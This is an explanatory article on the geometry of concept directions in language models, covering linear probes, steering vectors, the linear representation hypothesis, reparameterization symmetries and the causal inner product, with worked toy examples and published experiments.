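# The Geometry of Concept Directions in Language Models

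## What a concept direction is

Between its input and output text, a language model works only with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows in a space with one axis per number. A concept direction is a direction in that space that researchers propose as the counterpart of a concept such as gender, truth or sentiment. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept should be present. Much of the research into how language models work internally relies on concept directions, as do several techniques for monitoring models and changing their behaviour.

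Researchers in this field use the word "concept" loosely. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, even if it has no human name. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) use a narrower definition: a factor of variation that can be changed in isolation, such as the language of a sentence, which can change from French to English while the meaning stays the same. Gender is the standard example in the literature.

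### From text to activations

The models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A transformer first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

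Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that after the last layer, number L, the vector h at a given position is a plain sum:

h(L) = embedding + (attention update 1 + MLP update 1) + … + (attention update L + MLP update L)

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it.

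OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per token for gpt-oss-120b. Each layer makes two updates, so the model adds 72 updates to the starting embedding. Researchers often work with models that have fewer parameters, such as GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on labelling directions with vocabulary words, lists their widths as 768 and 4,096.

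### From an activation to a probability

At the far end of the model, every token in the vocabulary has a second vector of its own, the unembedding vector. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of that vector with the final activation: it multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With h for the final activation and u for an unembedding vector,

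P(next token is y) = exp(h · u(y)) / sum of exp(h · u(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary.

For gpt-oss-120b that sum has 201,088 terms. (Models also rescale the activation just before this step. The example below leaves that out.)

A made-up model with two dimensions and three tokens illustrates the arithmetic. Its unembedding vectors are (1, −2) for "king", (0, 2) for "queen" and (−1, 0) for "apple". Four pieces of text have the following final activations.

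| Text so far | Final activation | Score of "king" | Score of "queen" | Score of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is the | (0, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| My father is the | (2, −1) | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| She is the | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| My mother is the | (3, 1) | 1 | 2 | −3 |

After "He is the", softmax gives "king" a probability of 86.7%, "apple" 11.7% and "queen" 1.6%. After "She is the", "queen" has 90.9% and the other two about 4.5% each.

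### Three ways to obtain a concept vector

The simplest way to find a vector for the step from male to female in this model is to take a difference of means. The two female texts have an average activation of (2, 1), and the two male texts have an average of (1, −1). Subtracting the male average from the female average gives (1, 2).

Another method is to fit a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If the target is −1 for male texts and +1 for female ones, an ordinary least-squares fit gives the weights (0, 1). The probe therefore uses only the second coordinate, and it predicts all four targets exactly.

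The remaining recipe needs no texts at all. It subtracts one unembedding vector from another: "queen" minus "king" is (0, 2) − (1, −2) = (−1, 4). This vector has an exact meaning, because when one divides the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the long sum in the softmax formula cancels:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h · (u("queen") − u("king"))

For "He is the", the right-hand side is (0, −1) · (−1, 4) = −4, which is the gap between the two scores in the table. Moving the final activation along (−1, 4) therefore shifts the odds from "king" to "queen" more than an equally long move in any other direction.

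These three vectors for one concept point in different directions. The usual measure of how closely two vectors align is their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Here the cosine is 0.97 (an angle of 14 degrees) between the probe and the unembedding difference, 0.89 (27 degrees) between the probe and the difference of means, and 0.76 (41 degrees) between the difference of means and the unembedding difference.

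The directions differ because each method can pick up more than gender. If the first coordinate tracks how formal a text is, the difference of means includes formality as well as gender, because the two female texts happen to be more formal than the male ones by 1 on average. The probe avoided this only because the data were so clean. In general, a probe will use any clue that helps. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, in which case a probe for gender could pick up some French. The unembedding difference is unaffected by accidents in the choice of texts, but it includes whatever else separates the word "queen" from the word "king", and its exact meaning holds only at the model's last step. A phrase like "the gender direction" is therefore incomplete without saying who computed it, how, and from what.

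A concept vector has a direction and a length, while a concept direction ignores the length. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) therefore share a direction, male to female, and (−1, −2) has the opposite one, female to male. The direction is usually enough for reading a concept, but length matters a great deal for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. Adding (1, 2) to the activation of "He is the" gives (1, 1) and raises the probability of "queen" from 1.6% to 90.9%. Adding half that vector would have a weaker effect.

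### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts line up with directions grew out of an observation about single words; nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees it. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. The network was trained only to predict text and received no information about grammar or meaning. They looked at the one fixed vector it had learned for each word and found that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same offset. "Apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and the same held for relations of meaning. To answer a question such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", they scaled the vectors to length one, computed king − man + woman, and searched the vocabulary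 for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. The result was very close to "queen", though this one example doesn't show how often such sums find the right word.

Linear probes came from a different line of work. Alain and Bengio showed in 2016 that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat or a dog from vision networks, and did so better in deeper layers, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, recount. The name under which all of this now goes became popular only with Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction W(i), and if the activation for a text in which several features are present, with strengths x(1), x(2) and so on, is the sum

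x(1)·W(1) + x(2)·W(2) + …

They gave a reason to expect this as well as examples. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of weighted sums, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to retrieve. They also pointed out that only the last stage has to be linear. A network may need complicated processing to decide whether a sentence is sarcastic, but the hypothesis concerns only how it stores the result.

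Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted the papers that use the phrase: 2 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. With so many users the phrase came to stand for different things. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings that are now standard:

- Weak form: networks represent some or many of their features as linear directions.
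- Strong form: networks represent all, or the vast majority, of their features as linear directions.

Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since more linear examples are only weak evidence about whatever researchers have not yet found. He later wrote of the essay that he should have been more confident, and that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". His criticism there covered both the strong form and the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that humans can understand.

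The strong form has known exceptions. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Such cases led Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 definition, to concede in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had mixed up two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle violates the first claim but may still satisfy the second, which Olah considers the deeper of the two.

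The weak form has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some" features. They propose replacing the general question with questions about one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and set of texts. That seems right, and the better experiments already do this. Barez and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

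### Four separate questions

Calling a concept "linear" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The weakest claim is that one can recover the concept linearly, meaning that some weighted sum of the coordinates predicts it. The probe showed that this holds for gender in the toy model.

Concept vectors add and cancel only if the step from male to female is the same whatever else the text is about. This is a stricter condition than a probe needs to classify gender. If the activation of "My mother is the" moved from (3, 1) to (10, 1), the probe would still classify gender perfectly. But the step from father to mother would then be (8, 2), while the step from "he" to "she" would still be (1, 2), so no single gender vector would fit both. Garg and colleagues similarly distinguish linear representation, in which activations are sums of features,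 from linear accessibility, in which a linear readout can recover the features.

Whether a concept is readable is a separate question from whether the coordinate axes behave differently from directions chosen at random. If we rotate all the activations, unembedding vectors and probe weights of the toy model by 45 degrees, the activation of "He is the" becomes (0.71, −0.71) and the probe becomes (−0.71, 0.71), but no dot product changes, so every probability and probe reading stays the same. Gender is still perfectly readable, though it now lies along neither axis. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that rotating the residual stream of a real transformer, together with all the matrices that interact with it, also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The axes are special inside an MLP, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. *Privileged Bases in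 the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that the axes of the residual stream also stand out in trained models, contrary to what the theory suggests.

The last question is how many dimensions the activations use. Points on a sheet of paper in a room each have three coordinates but fill only two dimensions, and activations may likewise occupy far fewer dimensions than the vector has coordinates. The effective dimension is an estimate of how many they use. In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined in 2021, the token embeddings were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. The effective dimension, too, is independent of readability. Stretching the first coordinate of the toy model a thousandfold would put nearly all the variation along one line and reduce the effective dimension to about one, but gender could still be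 read from the second coordinate. The effective dimension is also not a count of concepts, because a model may store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition.

Researchers have brought seven kinds of evidence to these questions. Mathematical arguments derive what must hold, given assumptions about the model or the text it learns from. Probing studies fit linear probes to activations and measure how well the probes predict a concept on new texts. Tests of vector arithmetic add and subtract concept vectors and check where the result lands. Intervention studies change activations along a direction while the model runs and observe the output. They are needed because, as Lee and colleagues stress, a concept can be readable from an activation even if the model doesn't use it. Training experiments compare the geometry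 of models trained with one difference, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights). Checkpoint and layer studies follow a direction through copies of a model saved during training, or from one layer of a finished model to the next. Spectral measurements show how the spread of the activations divides among directions, and researchers use them to estimate effective dimension.

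## Symmetry arguments about angles and lengths

The three gender vectors of the toy model pointed in different directions, and cosines measured the angles between them. Papers on concept directions use the same geometry when they report that two concepts are at right angles or that one vector is longer than another. This assumes that the angle or length is a property of the model, but sometimes it only reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates for storing the model.

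A function-preserving reparameterization is a change of internal coordinates, with matching changes to the weights, that leaves every output the same. Rotating the whole toy model by 45 degrees was one example. If such a change alters a quantity, that quantity cannot be a property of the function the model computes, because two models that compute the same function have different values for it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this principle into a test for claims about concept directions.

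### Two models with identical outputs

The simplest case is the last step of the model, where the final activation h gives token y the score h · u(y). Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector b, and make two replacements:

u(y) → A u(y) + b

h → A⁻ᵀ h

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀ h) · (A u(y) + b) = h · u(y) + (A⁻ᵀ h) · b

The matrix cancels in the first term. The second term doesn't depend on y, so it adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. They conclude that training doesn't single out one correct way of measuring angles, and that there is no obvious reason for ordinary dot products between concept vectors to track meaning.

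An example with a four-word vocabulary shows how an angle can change. In model 1 below, the gender vector, "queen" minus "king", is (1, 0), and the language vector, "roi" minus "king", is (0, 1). Model 2 applies the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second coordinate to the first. The scores are for a text whose final activation is (2, −1) in model 1 and therefore (2, −3) in model 2.

| Token | Unembedding in model 1 | Unembedding in model 2 | Score in both |
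|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |

Both models give "queen" a probability of 64.4%, and their probabilities also match for every other token and every other text. The gender and language directions are at right angles in model 1, but in model 2 they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71. Adding ten times the second coordinate to the first, instead of one times, would raise the cosine to 0.995, and subtracting that amount would make it −0.995. A suitable choice of matrix can give the two concepts any angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

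Cosines between the unembedding vectors of single words are even less reliable, because they also depend on the shift b. In model 1, the vectors of "queen" and "roi" are at right angles. Adding (100, 100) to all four unembedding vectors raises the cosine between these two to 0.99995, again without changing any probability. The shift does not change differences between unembedding vectors, which is one reason to define concepts by differences.

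### What the outputs do determine

Some of the geometry is the same in both models. For example, "reine" minus "roi" equals "queen" minus "king" in each. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If we count only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores, two unembedding differences are parallel exactly when the log odds within one pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log odds within the other pair, whatever the text. Parallelism is thus a regularity in the model's predictions, so anyone who can see the probabilities can check it.

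They also proved a converse. If two models of the same width d give identical probabilities, then under a condition called diversity, their activations differ only by an invertible linear map. Diversity means that the activations and the unembedding differences each span all d dimensions. Because the probabilities are identical, both models have the same log odds between any token and a fixed reference token for every text. For d tokens whose unembedding differences from the reference token are linearly independent, these log odds give d linear equations for the d coordinates of the activation. Solving them expresses the first model's activation as a fixed matrix times the second model's.

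When the condition holds, a broad class of linear properties, including a form of linear probing, is present in either all models with a given output distribution or none of them. If the condition fails because, for example, no unembedding difference extends along the third axis, the output does not depend on the third coordinate of the final activation, and one could change that coordinate in any nonlinear way without affecting the output. Two vectors that are parallel in one model may then not be parallel in an equivalent model. The theorem also requires the models' output probabilities to be exactly equal, but those of separately trained models are only close.

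### The freedom depends on where one reads

The softmax argument applies at only one place in the network and assumes that the activation there can be any vector. Real transformers restrict the activation further, mainly through normalization, the rescaling step that the toy model left out. The most common kind today, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives every vector the same length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. An older kind, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. "Rotation" in the table and below includes mirror reflections.

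| Place in the network | Changes of coordinates that can leave all outputs the same |
|---|---|
| Final activation, going by the softmax formula alone | Any invertible map |
| Residual stream without normalization | Any invertible map |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1), up to sign |
| Queries and keys in attention | Any invertible map, with the inverse transpose on the other side |
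| Queries and keys with rotary position embedding | A separate rotation and rescaling for each pair of coordinates |

Every layer reads the residual stream vector x through some matrix M and writes its update through another. If we multiply the stream by an invertible matrix S, we can preserve each layer's computation by multiplying every writing matrix by S and every reading matrix by S⁻¹, because (M S⁻¹)(S x) = M x. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) uses this argument to show that any invertible S leaves the output unchanged in a transformer without normalization.

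Normalization breaks the argument, because it comes between the stream and the reading matrix. The matrix from the example turns (1, 0) into (1, 0), which still has length 1, but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), which has length 1.41. RMSNorm would then shrink the second vector and leave the first alone. No fixed reading matrix can undo a factor that varies from text to text. A rotation changes no lengths, so it passes through normalization intact. (So does a uniform rescaling of the whole stream, because RMSNorm divides it out again, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only ratios of lengths in the stream are therefore safe from such changes.)

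The gains need some care because they act on each coordinate separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates pass directly through RMSNorm. For a general rotation, one must first merge the gains into the next reading matrix, which is always possible because both are linear. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that one can then rotate the embeddings, all the reading and writing matrices and the unembeddings together without changing the network's outputs. They applied the theorem by rotating the activations onto the axes of greatest variation and deleting the least important coordinates, which removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on their test tasks.

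LayerNorm allows fewer rotations than RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting the average singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation that moves this direction changes what the subtraction removes. The restriction depends partly on where the model does the subtraction. Ashkboos and colleagues do it earlier, inside the embeddings and the writing matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs and makes every rotation available.

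RMSNorm commutes with rotations of the residual stream but not with general invertible linear maps, as *DOTResize* (2025), a paper on making models narrower, notes. Researchers often state the symmetry more loosely than these results support. Elhage and colleagues, for example, wrote in their 2023 paper on privileged bases that one could apply any invertible linear map to the residual stream and get an identical function. This holds for the simplified transformers of the theory, which have no normalization, but not for models with RMSNorm. Their experiment used only rotations. They multiplied a trained model's matrices by a random rotation or its inverse, and the test loss, initially about 3.02, rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

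The correction matters for concept directions. If every invertible map were allowed, a cosine between two directions in the residual stream would be as arbitrary as the 0.71 in the example. Since only rotations and uniform rescalings are allowed, that cosine is the same in all the equivalent versions. The single coordinates are not, so the architecture gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean anything. (That some coordinates stand out in trained models anyway is a matter of training. Jackson (2023), in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer*, points out that plain gradient descent preserves the rotational symmetry and the popular optimizer Adam doesn't.)

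A quantity can pass the rotation test and still not be determined by the outputs. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network of width 64 whose inputs filled only 8 dimensions. Of the 2,048 weights in one matrix, 1,792 acted on directions that never occurred, and changing them had no effect on the outputs. A residual-stream direction that no later layer reads could likewise be changed without affecting the outputs.

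### The last normalization

Modern transformers also normalize just before the unembedding, which restricts the matrices that the softmax argument can use. RMSNorm without gains puts all final activations on a sphere. The matrix that turned model 1 into model 2 would stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, which RMSNorm without gains cannot produce.

The unembedding is a linear map, so it turns the sphere of final hidden states into an ellipsoid. All of a model's output scores lie on this ellipsoid, whose shape depends on the unembedding vectors. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, were from each model's ellipsoid. Each output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. Recovering the ellipsoid from outputs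 is much harder, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues did it for a model of width 64, and Carlini and colleagues did it for Pythia-14M, another very small model.

An outsider who knows the architecture and fits the ellipsoid learns the unembedding vectors up to a rotation. Khilar shows that no one can learn more from the scores, because rotating the activations and the unembedding vectors together leaves every score the same. Softmax alone doesn't determine the angles between concepts, but softmax with a final normalization can, if the activations cover enough of the sphere.

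This result has two limitations. First, it holds for unembedding vectors after the gains are folded into them, which changes the angles. With a gain of 2 on the first coordinate, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Researchers who treat the gains differently will therefore get different cosines from the same model. Second, an angle that the outputs determine may still have nothing to do with meaning, so Park and colleagues' doubt about ordinary dot products still applies.

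### Queries and keys

A network's function constrains angles least inside attention. An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in each attention step) computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and uses the dot product q · k to score how much the first token should draw on the second. Nothing else in the network depends on q or k, so applying any invertible map to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves the network's output unchanged, though it can change the angles among the queries and among the keys. In the simplest case, the map multiplies by a constant. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant preserves the function but can change how heads rank by the size of their gradients.

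Many current models also use rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating successive pairs of query and key coordinates. A change of coordinates must be compatible with those rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing models at lower precision, considers only rotations and finds that one free angle per pair remains. Yao and colleagues also allow changes in length and find that each pair can be rescaled independently, which can change the cosines between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles. Tripling the first pair of coordinates gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8. Dividing the first pair in every query by three keeps all attention scores the same.

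Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys whose cosine with other keys is high. They don't dispute that it works. But two versions of the same model, with identical outputs, could discard different tokens. They propose another measure of how interchangeable two keys are, namely the average squared difference between the scores that the two keys would receive from the queries the model actually produces:

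d(k₁, k₂)² = average over q of (q · k₁ − q · k₂)²

It consists entirely of attention scores, so no function-preserving change of query and key coordinates can alter it.

### Why probes and displacements transform differently

The difference of means is a displacement, a step from one activation to another, while a linear probe is a set of weights. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Bh, then a displacement v becomes Bv, but a probe w must become B⁻ᵀw to keep its output w · h the same. For instance, doubling all activations doubles every displacement and halves every probe's weights.

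Unembedding differences transform like probes, because the model uses them to read the final activation. In model 1, the vector (1, 0) reads gender, and adding (1, 0) to the activation changes the gender odds but not the language odds. In model 2, (1, 0) still reads gender, but the displacement that changes gender alone is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the probe. Steering with the probe in model 2 would raise the log odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1.

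Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only formula that converts any probe into the matching displacement, whatever the coordinates, is the one that always gives zero. The idea of the proof can be seen in the plane, with a probe that reads the first coordinate. The maps that preserve this reading send (x, y) to (x, cx + dy), for any c and any nonzero d. Since these maps leave the probe unchanged, they must also leave its matching displacement unchanged. The only vector that all of them leave unchanged is (0, 0).

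Comparing a probe with a displacement by cosine therefore requires choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, such as the ordinary dot product or the causal inner product of Park and colleagues. Once the inner product is chosen, rotations and uniform rescalings don't change the comparison of directions. Length also matters when the probe's own weights are used as a steering vector, and a rescaling that lengthens the displacement shortens the probe's weight vector. Li and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem in a method for making a model's answers more truthful. They scaled the chosen direction to length one and then multiplied it by the standard deviation of the activations along it, which scales with the activations.

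### The audit by Yao and colleagues

Yao and colleagues sorted commonly reported quantities by the largest family of transformations that leaves them unchanged. An affine map is any invertible matrix followed by a shift. A similarity is a rotation, a uniform rescaling and a shift. An isometry is a rotation and a shift, so it preserves lengths as well as angles. A selection from their audit follows.

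| Largest family of changes | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | The exact number of dimensions the activations span; whether one subspace contains another; the dimension of their overlap |
| Similarities | Cosines and right angles; leading principal components (the directions of greatest variation); effective rank and participation ratio (two estimates of effective dimension); agreement about nearest neighbours |
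| Isometries | Lengths and distances; the size of a steering vector; the number of dimensions whose variation exceeds a fixed threshold; reconstruction error |

The claims usually called the linear representation hypothesis need only the first row. They include the claims that a weighted sum predicts gender, that the step from male to female is constant, and that an activation is a sum of feature vectors. All three remain true under any affine map, as long as the probe has a constant term to absorb the shift. Researchers often offer cosines and spectra as evidence for these claims, but those measurements belong in the second row. They depend on geometry that the claims don't need, so a result about right angles can fail in an equivalent model where the hypothesis still holds. Estimates of effective dimension can fail in the same way, as the stretched coordinate of the toy model showed.

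An analysis with several steps is normally only as robust as its most demanding step. The difference of means, for example, needs no angles or lengths. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed one such vector for a model's refusal of harmful requests. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, and they present the results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but object that the two interventions use different mathematical objects, so the joint conclusion is stronger than either result supports. The objection seems fair, but more about wording than substance, because a displacement determines a direction and the ordinary dot product makes the removal well defined.

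### One particular set of weights

A natural objection is that training produces one set of weights, not a family of equivalent models, and the angles and lengths in those weights are real properties of the trained model. If two keys in a released model have a cosine of 0.8, that value is fixed, and the existence of an equivalent model with a cosine of 0 doesn't help someone trying to understand this one.

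Yao and colleagues accept the objection but question what such a fact describes. If the value varies among equivalent versions of the model, it describes these weights and the procedure that produced them, and the function the model computes does not determine it. Researchers must show that the value is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general than one training run. Yao and colleagues think researchers rarely do this.

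Whether a result needs checking across training runs with different seeds depends on the claim. An engineer who uses a probe to monitor a single deployed model doesn't need other runs, because the probe only has to work on that model's weights. A general claim such as "language models store gender and language at right angles" does require several runs, even in the residual stream, where rotations don't change the angle. If ten runs all gave angles near 90 degrees, that would be good evidence that this architecture and training procedure tend to produce nearly right angles, but it wouldn't show that a model needs them to make the same predictions.

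## Theorems on when concepts become linear and orthogonal

Even if a model's outputs don't determine the angles between its vectors, one can choose a way of measuring angles that reflects meaning. Park and colleagues did this in the paper that defined a concept as a factor of variation one can change in isolation. Their theorems, like the others in this section, cover only the last step of a model, where the softmax formula combines the final activation with the unembedding vectors. They don't apply to the earlier layers, where much of the research on probing and steering is done.

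### Concepts as pairs of words

A concept in this theory is a hidden variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next word. Because it is hidden, Park and colleagues identify it through counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because no word can undergo both at once.

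A concept has an unembedding direction g if the differences within all its pairs point the same way, whatever their lengths. If so, "queen" minus "king" equals αg for some positive number α, and the log-odds formula for two words gives the measurement theorem at once:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = α (h · g)

The same g therefore acts as a probe for every pair, and only α differs between pairs.

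The intervention theorem applies to a displacement s of the activation that has a positive dot product with the g of its target concept and a dot product of zero with the g of every separable concept. Adding c·s to the activation changes the log odds of a pair by cα(s · g), which grows in proportion to c for the target concept and is zero for the separable concepts. In the sheared model 2 of the previous section, the displacement (1, −1) meets these requirements for gender because its dot product is 1 with the gender direction (1, 0) and 0 with the language direction (1, 1).

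Both theorems show what a shared direction can do if one exists. Experiments are needed to find out which concepts have one.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it puts the directions of every pair of causally separable concepts at right angles. The inner product of two vectors a and b can be written as a · Mb, where M is a symmetric matrix. If the directions g₁ and g₂ of two separable concepts are at right angles under M, then (Mg₁) · g₂ = 0, which is the condition that a steering vector for the first concept must meet. So, given enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's reading direction by M produces its steering direction. Yao and colleagues proved that no formula can make this conversion from probe to displacement without a choice of inner product.

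Finding M directly would take reliable directions for thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: learning that a randomly drawn word is French gives almost no information about its gender. The estimate then follows in three steps:

1. Take d mutually separable concepts, scale their directions to length one under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Right angles mean that GᵀMG is the identity matrix, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
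2. The assumption about the vocabulary implies that the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, Cov(u), equals GD⁻¹Gᵀ for some diagonal matrix D.
3. If D is the identity, the two expressions coincide and M = Cov(u)⁻¹.

The third step is to choose the d numbers in M that the right angles leave undetermined. For LLaMA-2 7B, d is 4,096. Park and colleagues have no principle for picking these numbers.

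The two four-word models with identical outputs show what the estimate does. In model 1 the covariance matrix is [[0.25, 0], [0, 0.25]], with the inverse [[4, 0], [0, 4]]. In model 2, where the ordinary angle between gender and language was 45 degrees, the covariance is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and the inverse is

M = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]

The inner product of gender and language in model 2 is therefore (1, 0) · M(1, 1) = (1, 0) · (0, 4) = 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal again. Both concept vectors have length 2 under this measure in either model. Multiplying gender by M gives (4, −4), which has the same direction as the steering vector (1, −1).

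The same happens with any other invertible matrix, because the change in the covariance cancels the change in the vectors. Angles under this inner product therefore stay the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the softmax probabilities, but they depend on the vocabulary. If we add a synonym of "king" with the same unembedding vector, masculine English words outnumber each of the other kinds, and the angle between gender and language becomes 99.6 degrees in both models, although neither concept has changed.

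In practice, researchers usually do the equivalent by whitening the unembedding vectors. They subtract the average vector and multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. The ordinary dot product of two whitened vectors is then their causal inner product.

### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. Most are grammatical, such as verb to past tense or noun to plural, and the rest include gender, country to capital, four pairs of languages, and common to uncommon synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. They used only words that form a single token, which excluded "princess" because the model splits it in two. They kept French "est" even though the same token begins "estuary" and "estrogen", which adds noise.

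For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along it. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out differences aligned with the direction much better than differences between 100,000 random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part, as in "bus" and "seats". Its pairs may not share a single change of meaning, since a bus is not related to its seats in the way a tree is related to its leaves. This is a more likely reason than a lack of data, because the relation had 13 pairs, more than several concepts that succeeded.

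Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mostly within groups of related concepts, such as the ten about verbs. Capitalization also overlapped with three of the four language pairs. Park and colleagues suggest this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalizes all nouns, while French and Spanish have similar conventions.

The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were close to perpendicular. It did worse on the concept of word frequency, which had high cosines with many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to capture meaning but the causal one still worked, possibly because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens.

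The measurement theorem passed a test on Wikipedia text. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated 218 French passages from 214 Spanish ones, and the gender direction didn't.

For the intervention theorem, they used ChatGPT-4 to generate prompts that call for the word "king", such as "Long live the", and kept 15 that LLaMA-2 would continue with that word. When they added increasing multiples of the gender steering vector, the odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" did not change. For "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" fell out of the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most probable next word became "woman". However, the 15 prompts are less independent than they look, because at the last step the shift in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with a fixed difference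 of unembedding vectors, which is the same for every prompt. The experiment confirms a property of the unembedding vectors of a few words, but provides little evidence about how the model handles text.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts don't come in counterfactual pairs. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They identify an attribute such as "animal" with the set of tokens that have it, and call "mammal" subordinate to "animal" if every mammal token is also an animal token.

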